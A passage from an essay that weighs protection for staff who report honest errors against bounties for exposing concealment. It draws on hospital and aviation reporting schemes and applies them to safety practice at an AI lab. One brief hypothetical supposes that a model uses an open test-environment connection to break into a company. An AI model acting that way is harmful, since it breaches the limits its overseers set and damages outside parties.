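These accounts explain how a prosecution could silence people, but not how many it did. The interviewers recruited partly by word of mouth, after the verdict, and had no earlier interviews for comparison. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) points out that nurses were already wary before the trial. In a 2018 survey of hospital staff, cited in *Understanding the peer, manager, and system influence on patient safety* (2020), only 47% of answers about whether their hospital responded to errors without punishment were positive, and no other topic in the survey scored lower.

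A year after the verdict, the expected collapse in error reporting had not happened everywhere. Two large hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, told Becker's Hospital Review that staff were reporting more errors than before. Hackensack had simplified its reporting system and started to recognise employees who reported near-misses, and staff at both groups had fewer COVID patients to deal with. An executive at another group, St. Joseph's Health, said that a single case like Vaught's could destroy years of trust. These accounts may all be right, since a determined employer can offset some of the fear.

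The whistleblower complicates this lesson, because reporting the hospital to outsiders allowed other hospitals to learn from the case. *A failure in the medication delivery system* describes how Henry Ford Health used it to improve its own medication safety. The analysis drew on news reports, Vanderbilt's corrective plan and the state's criminal investigation, and it concludes that none of this would have been possible without disclosure. The case therefore supports whistleblowing about an institution far more strongly than it supports convicting a nurse who self-reported.

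### More reports or more errors?

Pennsylvania has better data than the individual hospital groups, because it requires hospitals to report every event that harmed a patient or could have. In Patient Safety Learning's reports, the state's total was 278,548 in 2020, though *2020 Pennsylvania Patient Safety Reporting* notes that COVID appeared to have affected reporting. The total was 256,679 in 2022, the year of the verdict (*Patient safety trends in 2022*, 2023). It recovered to 287,997 in 2023, very close to the 2021 level (*Patient safety trends in 2023*, 2024), and rose to 315,418 in 2024 (*Patient safety trends in 2024*, 2025).

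Reports fell by about a tenth in 2022, the year of Vaught's conviction, then rebounded. This is weak evidence that the conviction temporarily scared nurses away from reporting, because the trial took place in another state, almost three months of the year had passed before the verdict, and the pandemic was still disrupting hospitals.

Even a clean comparison of report counts would be hard to interpret, because the number of reports depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them people report. A ward that makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them files 20 reports. A safer ward that makes 50 errors and reports 60% of them files 30, so it looks worse.

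Counts of serious harm are easier to interpret than counts of near-misses, because deaths are hard to hide. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, found that drug errors causing death or serious harm rose from 166 in 2020 to 294 in 2023. Some of that increase may come from better detection, but staff probably could not have concealed most such cases in either year. Near-miss counts can easily depend more on how willing staff are to report than on any change in safety. If engineers at a lab report twice as many open connections as last year, the lab may have become careless, or the engineers may have started to trust their managers.

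The same ambiguity weakens Edmondson's hospital study, since units with more recorded errors may have made more errors. Her best evidence against this is a comparison of errors that staff volunteered with errors that also appeared in the charts. If units with good managers had just made more mistakes, the link between good management and errors should have been about as strong in the charts as in the voluntary reports.

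### Can people feel too safe?

Some researchers think that advocates have oversold psychological safety. In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) report five studies in which job performance improved as psychological safety rose from low to moderate levels, but fell at high levels. It fell less where people felt collectively accountable for results. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli says, for example, that patients want a nurse administering medicine to follow the standard procedure every time, not to experiment.

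Advocates of psychological safety dispute the statistics. A critical summary of *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, on a website devoted to the subject, objects that the downturns were very small, rested on sparse data and conflicted with some of the paper's own models. It also objects to treating nursing as routine work. *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, a longer critique, argues that Eldor and colleagues confuse psychological safety with low standards and avoiding conflict.

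The decline could be real without undermining the case for candour. Eldor and colleagues measured how well people did their jobs, and a nurse might follow procedure a little less strictly yet report far more of the lapses. Edmondson had already warned in 1999 that discussing and experimenting take time, which may be wasted on repetitive tasks. Some work at an AI lab should be routine, such as checking that a test environment has no internet access, but other work needs discussion, such as deciding what a model's strange notes mean.

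*When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* presents a harder challenge. According to a summary, the study used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 New York City schools over three years. Considering psychological safety alone, schools with more of it were less likely to meet a federal performance target. Schools did best over time when psychological safety was relatively low and teachers felt strongly accountable. The researchers, who had not expected this, suggest that without accountability people speak freely about things that don't improve their work.

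But even in the low group of schools, psychological safety was not low in absolute terms, and the target did not measure whether teachers admitted errors. Accountability also differs from suspicion. A team can require an engineer to explain a faulty test without anyone present earning money from the explanation.

### What a bounty might do to the engineer's team

None of these studies tested bounties among colleagues, so any prediction about such bounties is an inference. Suppose the engineer's lab adopts a scheme that supporters of suspicion might favour, in which staff have a week to report their own near-misses before colleagues can earn a bounty for exposing any that remain hidden.

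The theory predicts the least damage when the mistake is obvious and the engineer trusts the lab to honour the week's grace. It predicts more when the engineer is unsure whether they have made a mistake. They might once have asked a teammate, "Does this setting look right to you?" Under the bounty, asking may start the week's grace period. And if the engineer decides that the setting is fine and turns out to be wrong, the teammate can testify that the engineer had suspected a problem.

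An engineer who thinks this through may stop asking, and the lab then loses the conversations in which people catch mistakes early. Clear rules would help, since in the studies that Frazier and colleagues combined, people who knew what their job required also tended to feel safer. Extinction Bounties' preference for a slightly "fuzzy" offence therefore looks especially risky here.

No one knows how large the loss would be. A bounty limited to falsified test results might frighten almost no one. But news of Vaught's case made some of the nurses whom Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed more guarded, even though they had never worked with her.

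To learn how the bounty affected reporting, the lab would have to search its records of test runs for faults, as Edmondson's investigators searched patients' charts, and check how many of those faults staff had already reported, before and after the bounty. Counting reports would not be enough, because tips about hidden violations might rise while questions and admissions fell, and managers would see only the tips.

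## The case for separating honest error from concealment

The third camp would excuse an engineer who admitted to leaving the connection open, and would pay colleagues to expose a manager who concealed the same fact. Excusing admitted errors is part of "just culture", an approach that hospitals adopted from aviation. The third camp adds the payments. Neither David Marx nor James Reason, two of the main writers on just culture, proposes paying informers.

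*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) reprints an airline's policy that comes close to this position, but without bounties. Staff must report every safety problem immediately, including their own breaches of procedure. The airline does not blame them for mistakes they report, but it can blame them for failing to report, as well as for recklessness and intentional damage.

Marx contrasts this with the policy of an American airline, where an employee who makes an error of judgement gets five days without pay even if they tell management within ten minutes. A second mishap means dismissal, and failing to report one can too. Someone who has already had one mishap therefore stands to lose their job either way, and has little reason to report another.

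### Marx's three classes

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer by training, originally sorted conduct into four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule-breaking. By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he was using three.

Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is fine, such as doing a task from memory. Reckless behaviour is choosing to endanger others, as a drunk driver does. Marx would respond to human error mainly by improving the system, to at-risk behaviour by coaching people as well, and to reckless behaviour with punishment. According to Marx, hospital staff say that at-risk behaviour causes the most harm.

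Three of Marx's examples come from blood transfusion. In one, a technologist on her way to the refrigerator stops to answer a colleague's question and then takes out the wrong units of blood. In another, a patient complains about the bright lights, so a worker labels the blood samples at the nurses' station, although the rules require labeling them at the bedside. She picks up someone else's tube by mistake, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. In the third, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor avoids asking for a required second check and forges a colleague's initials on the form. The blood is correct and nobody is hurt.

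Marx considers the forgery the worst of the three because he judges people by the risk they chose to take. Discipline often depends on the outcome instead. One Texas hospital used to give nurses points for medication errors, with 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. By Marx's estimate, an intoxicated nurse who was lucky might score 10 to 20, while a well-meaning nurse whose slip killed a patient might score over 80. A lab that judged its staff this way would pay little attention to near-misses, even reckless ones.

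The colleague exposed the forgery when she noticed her own initials and told the supervisor. A bounty for exposing concealment is supposed to encourage this kind of report.

### Reason's substitution test

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) offers a series of questions for judging an act that contributed to an accident or a serious near-miss. Did the person intend the harm? Were they under the influence of drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and if so, could people actually follow it? Someone who ignored a good procedure may have been reckless, but if the procedure was unworkable, Reason blames the system.

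The next step is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. Blame is pointless if someone else from the same field, with similar qualifications and experience, would probably have acted the same way given how events looked at the time. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done something similar.

A person who fails the test may still not be mainly to blame, because they may have been poorly trained. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in Britain. Most competent technicians would have done the job better, but Reason mainly blames the system because this one was hardworking, largely self-taught and poorly supervised.

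James Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Excusing the rest would be a mistake, because front-line staff usually know who habitually bends the rules. If they see those people get away with it every day, they stop believing discipline is fair. Staff are also among the most likely victims of a reckless colleague.

A lab could apply the substitution test to the engineer by asking several others with similar experience to set up the same environment from the same instructions. If two out of five also leave the connection open, the lab should rewrite the instructions. If all five close it, the lab should ask who trained the original engineer. Skipping a final check that the whole team skips would be at-risk behaviour. Skipping it and then ticking a box to say it was done would be closer to forging the initials.

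Reason's questions are about the act that caused the problem. The third position also requires asking what the engineer did after finding out about the problem, because an engineer can make a blameless mistake and later knowingly hide it. Marx calls keeping quiet about an error "the greatest evil of all", because it stops everybody else from learning.

### The price of keeping quiet

A rough calculation shows why the plan might need both halves. The figures are made up, and the calculation comes from neither Marx nor Reason. Let R be the harm to the engineer from reporting, including embarrassment and any punishment. Let q be the chance that someone else reveals the error, and F the penalty if that happens, say $100,000. The average penalty for staying silent is q × F, so a purely self-interested engineer reports if R is smaller than q × F.

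| Situation | q | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting (R) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 10% | $10,000 | $20,000 | Silence |
| Bounty | 40% | $40,000 | $20,000 | Report |
| Bounty, but the lab punishes self-reports in full | 40% | $40,000 | $100,000 | Silence |
| Distrust leads people to hide their work | 3% | $3,000 | $5,000 | Silence |

In the second case, the bounty produces a report that the lab would not otherwise have received. In the third, no bounty could produce a report, because even a 99% chance of exposure makes silence cost only $99,000, which is less than reporting costs. In the last, people respond to the bounty by showing each other less of their work. This makes the engineer's mistake less likely to come out, so the engineer keeps quiet even though reporting has become much cheaper.

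Much therefore depends on whether bounties would raise or lower q. We can't tell from the cartel experiments, because the players in a cartel always knew it existed and had no work to hide from each other.

Reducing what people lose by reporting is a more dependable way to learn of mistakes that few others could notice. If reporting costs the engineer $20,000, it is worthwhile only if the engineer sees more than a 20% chance of exposure. At $1,000, anything over 1% is enough. If the lab thanks people so warmly that they lose nothing by reporting, even slight guilt is enough reason to report.

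But forgiving the error whether or not the engineer reports it could backfire. Suppose exposure by a teammate then brought only embarrassment, equivalent to losing $10,000. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence would be $1,000, so an engineer who expected reporting to cost $5,000 would say nothing. It therefore matters that the airline promises no blame only to people who report.

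The calculation leaves out most of the motives that make people decent. An engineer who worries about what a model might do with an open connection may report the connection despite serious personal consequences. The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows there is something to report.

Extinction Bounties proposes giving all the fines to the first person to confess, who would then profit at their teammates' expense. The lab would hear about the mistake quickly, but other teams would learn to keep their work away from each other, which lowers q. Hanson's rule of a lower fine but no bounty avoids this, and a lab could go further by waiving the fine entirely.

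### Why pilots wouldn't write to their regulator

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

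The following spring, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect such reports. The agency promised not to use them against the people who sent them, and offered to waive punishment in most cases. Linda Connell, who later ran the scheme that replaced the programme, says in *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA's programme received no reports in six months.

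*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains why pilots were suspicious of the FAA. They believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given it for earlier research on near-collisions. The FAA had also promised immunity to people who reported near-collisions under a scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971, but it revoked the promise after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. By 1975 the FAA was asking the same people to trust it again, while it still had the power to fine them or suspend their licences.

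The main pilots' union told the FAA that the FAA should not be the one to receive the reports. NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish anybody. It took over collecting the reports in April 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In the first three months NASA received 1,464 reports, and more than 99% of the relevant ones identified the sender.

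Eisenbraun mentions a roughly tenfold increase in reports when NASA took over, which conflicts with Connell's account that the earlier FAA programme had received none. Either way, the FAA had been getting very few. Because the FAA had already offered a waiver, much of the change probably came from having NASA receive the reports instead. But Connell also recalls an FAA official insisting on strong immunity to get people to report, and aviation organisations that had opposed the first programme now encouraged their members to take part.

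NASA's procedure gave people practical reasons to trust it. An analyst could call the reporter with questions, then detach the strip with the reporter's name and mail it back as a receipt. After that, the report no longer identified anyone.

Some reports mattered only when combined with others. One pilot approaching Las Vegas at night was told to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. On its own, this report might have looked like one pilot's confusion, but NASA already had a similar one. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

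### What the American scheme forgives

Reynard, who directed the NASA scheme, distinguishes two kinds of protection in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. "Use immunity" means that the FAA cannot use a report as evidence against the people involved. "Transactional immunity" protects the reporter from punishment even when the FAA learns of the violation some other way. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

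The second kind has strict conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
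- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The 10-day limit resembles the one-week grace period in the imagined bounty scheme, and the words "should have" make it just as unclear when the 10 days start.

Excluding accidents also creates a problem. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If a lab copied this rule, it would protect an engineer who left a connection open, but perhaps not one who made the same mistake and whose model then used the connection to break into a company. Marx would object that both engineers took the same risk. The exclusion may make the scheme easier for the public to accept, but it reduces protection for the people who have the most to explain.

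The original waiver was more generous because one report protected everyone involved in an incident, so a pilot could describe a colleague's mistake without getting the colleague into trouble. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver had blocked another 116.

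After protests from aviation groups and a hearing in Congress, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report. Two pilots in the same cockpit then each had their own reason to file. This is a mild form of the race to confess that supporters of suspicion want, although neither pilot gains from the other's punishment.

Reporting grew despite the narrower waiver. The scheme received about 400 reports a month at the start and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s, according to Reason. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Some of this growth must come from more flying and easier filing, since airlines can now send NASA copies of their internal reports electronically. People also report for reasons other than fear of punishment, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA.

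### A company scheme and a national law

A lab may have more to learn from British Airways, which ran its scheme internally. Its flight crews had to report safety incidents under their own names. The airline promised not to discipline them except in the rare cases where someone took a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have taken. According to Reason, crews filed more than three times as many reports in 1995 as in 1990, when the scheme started. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds.

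More reports and fewer serious ones is the pattern one would hope for, but the airline classified the reports itself and there was no comparison group. Someone also has to act on what people report. Reason mentions a Swedish study in which a new incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce accidents.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that required staff such as pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, and guaranteed them confidentiality and immunity from punishment. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that the law, unusually, also makes it an offence to breach that confidentiality.

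According to a Danish paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, flight reports increased by more than 75% between August 2001 and July 2003. The new air traffic reports also included a substantial number of incidents of a type that nobody had previously reported, which gave the authority its first data on them to analyse.

The law made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so these figures can't show how much each change contributed. They also come from the people who introduced the system. Dekker and Laursen (2007) write that every system that moved to confidential reporting saw a huge rise in reports, but their evidence includes the Danish experience, so their claim is not fully independent support.

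Aviation provides fairly good evidence for protecting people who report honest errors. It provides almost no evidence for adding bounties for exposing those who hide them, because none of these schemes paid anyone to expose a colleague.

### Who decides what was honest?

Marx admits that the line between a bad habit and recklessness is hard to draw and shifts. Everyone would think a surgeon reckless for walking into an operating theatre without scrubbing. Yet on the wards, doctors may clean their hands only about half as often as they should, and nobody acts because everyone is used to it. Marx concludes that what counts as reckless ultimately depends on the local culture. If a hospital declares something reckless but never enforces the rule, staff will soon ignore it.

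This is a serious problem for the substitution test. Suppose everyone on a team leaves failed safety tests out of its reports. A similar employee in their place would probably do the same, so a careless judge might use the test to excuse the concealment. Reason reduces this danger by asking about deliberate rule-breaking first. Even so, a lab would be wise to choose some judges from outside the team and tell staff in advance that other people's silence does not excuse their own.

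Judges may also be biased. Marx found that hospital staff had radically different ideas of how accountable doctors and nurses should be for failing to clean their hands. A lab could easily be gentler with a famous researcher whom a competitor wants to hire than with a contractor.

Drawing the line in the wrong place can also make reports unreliable. The FAA forgives only inadvertent violations, so a person who took a deliberate shortcut has a reason to leave it out of a report. Marx warns that under such rules, employees will claim to have followed procedure conscientiously. Yet at one American airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly through habits that workers did not realise were dangerous. If the engineer reports the open connection but not the skipped check, the lab may fix the software without addressing the habit of skipping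 the check.

In Marx's experience, people first report faulty equipment, then colleagues' errors, then their own errors, and finally their own deliberate violations. By that account, a lab that receives many tips about colleagues may still be far from the stage where staff report their own shortcuts.

Alignment concerns are harder to judge than network settings. If a team calls a model's strange behaviour harmless and is wrong, its members may have lied, or they may have made a poor judgement in good faith. If a rule required them to report certain kinds of results, whatever they thought of them, a judge would not have to work out what they believed. The rule would not help with doubts that were never written down.

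Staff may also distrust whoever judges them, even if the rules are good. This problem defeated the FAA in 1975. Reason quotes Marx's complaint that aviation had accumulated so many kinds of amnesty that an employee "needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it is safe to come forward. Marx helped develop a standard procedure for deciding when discipline is justified, which several American airlines used for maintenance staff with the support of the machinists' union.

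Reason's other remedy is to keep the people who receive reports separate from those who can punish. An internal department can receive the reports if staff see it as completely independent of operational managers. Hiding a reporter's identity is harder in a small company. If only four people at a lab set up test environments, removing the engineer's name from a report will not hide their identity from their manager.

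Bounties would make the judge's job even harder. Suppose the engineer waits nine days before reporting, and a teammate claims a bounty for exposing concealment. The judge has to decide whether the engineer was hiding something or just busy, and the teammate gets paid only if the judge finds concealment. Limiting bounties to acts that are hard to explain innocently, such as falsifying a test result or deleting a log, would avoid most of these disputes. A late report could then lead to a conversation with the engineer, with no bounty at stake.

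## What just-culture reforms in medicine achieved

Pilots usually share the danger when they make a mistake, whereas in medicine the patient gets hurt, the family may sue, and managers have often looked for someone to blame. Health services have spent more than twenty years trying to replace blame with just culture, so they offer the largest test of whether trust leads staff to report problems.

People who call just-culture reforms a success may mean that staff file more reports, that staff are less afraid, or that fewer patients get hurt. Any of these can happen without the others. If a hospital shortens its reporting form, for example, staff will probably file more reports even if they are as frightened as before. Nurses may also be calmer once a hospital stops suspending them, but still give the wrong drug just as often.

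### The practice that reformers attacked

Before the reforms, many hospitals treated an error as a failing of the person who made it. One Texas hospital applied this view through a point system that gave a nurse 70 points if the patient died.

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that harm caused by medical care killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, a figure quoted in *Electronic Clinical Safety Reporting System*. According to *Patient Safety Culture in EU Legislation*, that was more than car accidents, breast cancer or AIDS killed. The Institute argued that most errors came from badly designed systems, so punishing one nurse would not stop the next from making the same mistake. It wanted hospitals to report serious harm, and Congress to keep what hospitals learned from less serious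 events confidential. The reporting was meant to reduce injuries, and the Institute's goal was to halve errors within five years.

Denmark had a similar shock in 2001, when a review of 1,097 patient records found that 9% of people admitted to hospital suffered an adverse event. The researchers judged 40% of those events preventable.

### What each reform protects

The Danish parliament responded by unanimously passing a patient safety law in 2003, which took effect in January 2004. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005) describes how the law works. Front-line staff must report adverse events and near-misses, whether they were involved or only saw them. The regions that own the hospitals must analyse the reports and act on them. They then remove the names of patients and staff and send the reports to a national board, which must pass on the lessons.

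In return, nobody can use the report against the staff involved. According to Graversen (2019), this rules out discipline by the employer, action by the supervisory authority and criminal penalties from the courts. But the law protects only the report, so if a patient complains about the same event, the disciplinary authorities can still investigate it with their own evidence. This protection is close to what Reynard, at NASA, called use immunity.

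Legal protection for staff who report can also be withdrawn. In 2024 the Danish government was looking for 1,000 state jobs to cut and considered closing the reporting database. According to the hospital OUH's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2024*, the legal protection for staff was at risk too. Both survived after what the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Årsberetning 2024* (2025) calls a massive fight, and the regions took over the database. Danish nurses had reason to worry, since the FAA had once withdrawn its promise of immunity to American pilots, who then stopped reporting.

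The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 mainly protects information from use in lawsuits, and gives staff less protection from their own employers. A hospital can choose to send reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses them. An injured patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain material prepared for that organisation, though they can still get ordinary medical records. The Act also bars a hospital from punishing someone for making such a report in good faith, but the hospital can still punish the error described in the report.

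England has relied on guidance. In 2018 the National Health Service issued a just-culture guide that takes managers through questions much like Reason's, including the substitution test. Managers are supposed to use the guide only when they already suspect that an individual needs support or supervision to work safely. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework followed in 2022. It replaced rules that required a formal investigation of every "serious incident", and lets each organisation choose which events to review based on where it can learn most. Organisations must involve patients, families and staff, and must keep these reviews separate from decisions about discipline or legal liability, but neither the framework nor the guide gives anyone immunity.

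If the engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet reported the mistake, the Danish rules would stop the lab from using the report as grounds for dismissal. The American Act would keep the report away from people suing the lab. Under the English guidance, the engineer's protection would depend on whether a manager had read the guidance and agreed with it.

### More reports

Denmark's law created the national reporting system, which received 5,740 reports in its first year. The national board had expected about 3,000, and no earlier national figure exists for comparison. Staff could report anonymously, but most gave their names, which Lundgaard and colleagues take as a sign of confidence.

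Some of the reports led to changes. Copenhagen's hospitals, which already had their own scheme, received 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. In five of these cases, staff caught the error before the first incision. The hospitals then adopted a standard check before every operation. After 56 reports about infusion pumps and a detailed investigation, they rearranged the pumps so that each department had only one type. The national board did less with the reports it received. Its feedback consisted mostly of newsletters and six alerts, one of which warned that patients on psychiatric wards could use the plastic bags in litter bins to kill themselves.

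Danish incident reports reached 51,039 in 2013, then fell to 42,797 in 2016, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). The early growth came partly from a rule change that required staff to report all types of event from 2006. Graversen suggested that the later 16% fall happened either because people were using the system less or because safety was improving. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that only 4% of incidents reached the database. If that estimate is right, a drop in the share reported from 4% to 3.4% would explain the whole fall, with no change in safety.

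The best-known English reform took place at Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides mental health and community services around Liverpool. In 2016 it introduced a "restorative" version of just culture, in which managers start by asking who got hurt, what those people need and whose job it is to provide it, rather than which rule somebody broke. The trust froze suspensions except where there was evidence of a threat. It also rewrote its personnel policies, gave staff facts about incidents sooner to stop rumours, and cut the time allowed for the first review from five working days to 72 hours.

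Kaur, de Boer and colleagues found in *Restorative Just Culture* that reports of adverse events at the trust rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. They treat the rise as a sign of trust, assuming that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. But the rise began two years before the reform, and they had no comparison group. Two of the five researchers were executives of the trust, and a third was Sidney Dekker, whose work had inspired the reform.

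The trust's chief executive later presented figures for October 2021 to September 2022 that compare its reporting favourably with that of similar trusts nearby (Rafferty 2024, *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture*). Figures from one year cannot show whether the gap existed before 2016.

Other evidence has a similar weakness. *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing*, a before-and-after study, found that reports rose significantly when managers introduced a reporting system without punishment. The managers also set up a quality improvement team at the same time, so either change could have caused the rise. The American Act and England's 2022 framework are even harder to judge. American hospitals choose whether to take part, and the English health service was replacing its national reporting system, which the UK government describes as part of its 2019 safety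 strategy.

Hospital staff still report near-misses less often than mistakes that reach a patient. Famolaro, Hare and colleagues (2021) collected answers from 87,856 staff at 172 American hospitals for *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0*. On average, 83% said that people usually or always report a mistake that reaches a patient and could have caused harm but didn't. For mistakes caught before they reach the patient, the figure was 65%. The engineer's open connection, found and closed in a minute, is closer to the second kind of mistake.

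### Less fear

The same survey is the best regular measure of fear in American hospitals. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs it and publishes a score called Response to Error. The score is the average share of favourable answers to four statements, including one about whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them.

The score was 64% in 2021 and still 64% in 2024, when 284,036 people at 445 hospitals took part, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Those are the latest results. The hospital association HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026) announced that hospitals could submit data for the next round in June 2026.

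The 64% and the 47% that hospitals scored for non-punitive response in 2018 measure different things, because AHRQ issued a new version of the survey in between, with different wording and fewer questions. The gap therefore does not show that fear fell sharply. Hospitals also volunteer their data, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that they do not represent the whole country.

The range of scores between hospitals is more encouraging. In 2021 the lowest was 34% and the highest was 91%. Some of that gap comes from small hospitals with few respondents, but it suggests that employers under similar laws can differ greatly in how much they frighten their staff.

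To test whether adopting just culture moves a hospital up that range, Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals and compared their answers with AHRQ's survey and public quality ratings. According to a retired surgeon's column in Physician's Weekly (2018), 211 of the 270 hospitals had adopted just culture, yet just over half of hospital staff nationally still felt that their mistakes were held against them. The column reports a modest improvement in non-punitive response since 2007, while a summary on AHRQ's safety site reports none. Either result is disappointing for a reform that most of these hospitals had adopted.

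Edwards also asked how hospitals found the cases that doctors review to learn from each other's work. Self-reports were among the three main sources at only 25 hospitals, which were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture. This may be the study's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes the policy will lead people to report their own mistakes.

The study counted a hospital as an adopter if the person answering for it said it was, so a hospital that had held one training day could have qualified. The 33 hospitals that rated the effect of just culture as strongly positive did have a somewhat better review process, but respondents who liked the policy may also have rated the reviews more favourably. Edwards shows that announcing just culture achieves little, but does not establish whether practising it achieves more.

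Mersey Care did much more than make an announcement. The figures below come from the Social Partnership Forum's *When it's okay to tell the boss bad news* (2020), and the rates are calculated from them.

| Mersey Care | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,500 | more than 8,000 |
| Disciplinary investigations | 143 | 28 |
| Investigations per 1,000 staff | 41 | under 4 |
| Suspensions | 55 | 5 |

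The trust had grown by taking over other organisations, so the figures for the two years cover different workforces. Kaur and colleagues corrected for this by following two units, where disciplinary and suspension cases fell from 66 to 37, a large drop but smaller than the one in the table.

The fall in suspensions also does not show that staff became less afraid, because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people and managers did what they had promised. Evidence about fear has to come from staff. Before the reform, half the clinical staff said they felt inhibited about speaking up. The share who said that the trust treats people involved in errors fairly rose from 45.9% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. This is the best sign that the programme changed how staff felt, though 45% still did not agree. Kaur and colleagues cannot add much, because they interviewed directors and senior managers rather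 than front-line staff.

Research from other hospitals supports the narrower claim that decent treatment helps people recover after a mistake. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published between January 2021 and July 2026. Staff generally suffered less distress where employers were supportive and did not punish honest error. But most of the studies collected data at only one point in time, so calmer people may simply have judged their employers more kindly. None followed staff over time to see whether better treatment led them to report more or speak up more.

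### Fewer injured patients

The evidence for just-culture reforms is weakest on patient safety, the outcome that matters most. In *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature on Denmark's law and interviewed people who worked with it. They found no evidence that it had made patients safer, despite the substantial resources spent on reporting. Edwards likewise found no more of a link between just culture and hospitals' published safety results than chance would produce.

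Others are more positive about Denmark. The Health Foundation, a British charity, describes an evaluation that credits the reporting system with a "considerable impact" on safety culture. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* says that the system has undoubtedly made patients safer, but admits that staff find parts of it bureaucratic and useless for learning. The Society campaigned for the law, so its opinion is weaker evidence than a measured fall in injuries would be.

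Such a fall would be hard to measure even if it happened. Copenhagen had 12 reports of wrong-site surgery in about 384,000 operations, or about one in 32,000. If the new check made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance of six or fewer reports over the next 384,000 operations. A city's hospitals could therefore appear to halve the problem and have only fairly good evidence that the check had helped. If staff had become more willing to report in the meantime, a real improvement might not show up at all.

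American patients got safer as the pandemic eased. Adverse events among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, fell by 13–15% between 2021 and 2022, according to AHRQ (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Top 4 Takeaways from New AHA Safety Insights Report* (2025) describes later data from 2,430 hospitals, where infections, harmful falls and bedsores were all less common than in the middle of the pandemic. The Association believes that a better safety culture leads to better results. But AHRQ's score for Response to Error did not change between 2021 and 2024. The comparison is rough because different hospitals took part each time, but it gives little reason to credit the safer care to reduced fear, and emptier wards are a simpler explanation.

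Just culture may still protect patients. Because people reported mistakes, surgeons in Copenhagen now check which leg they are about to operate on, and this has very likely saved at least one patient from the wrong operation. The research lacks a study of a reform introduced in only some hospitals, with independent counts of injuries in those hospitals and the others.

### Managers, rank and angry families

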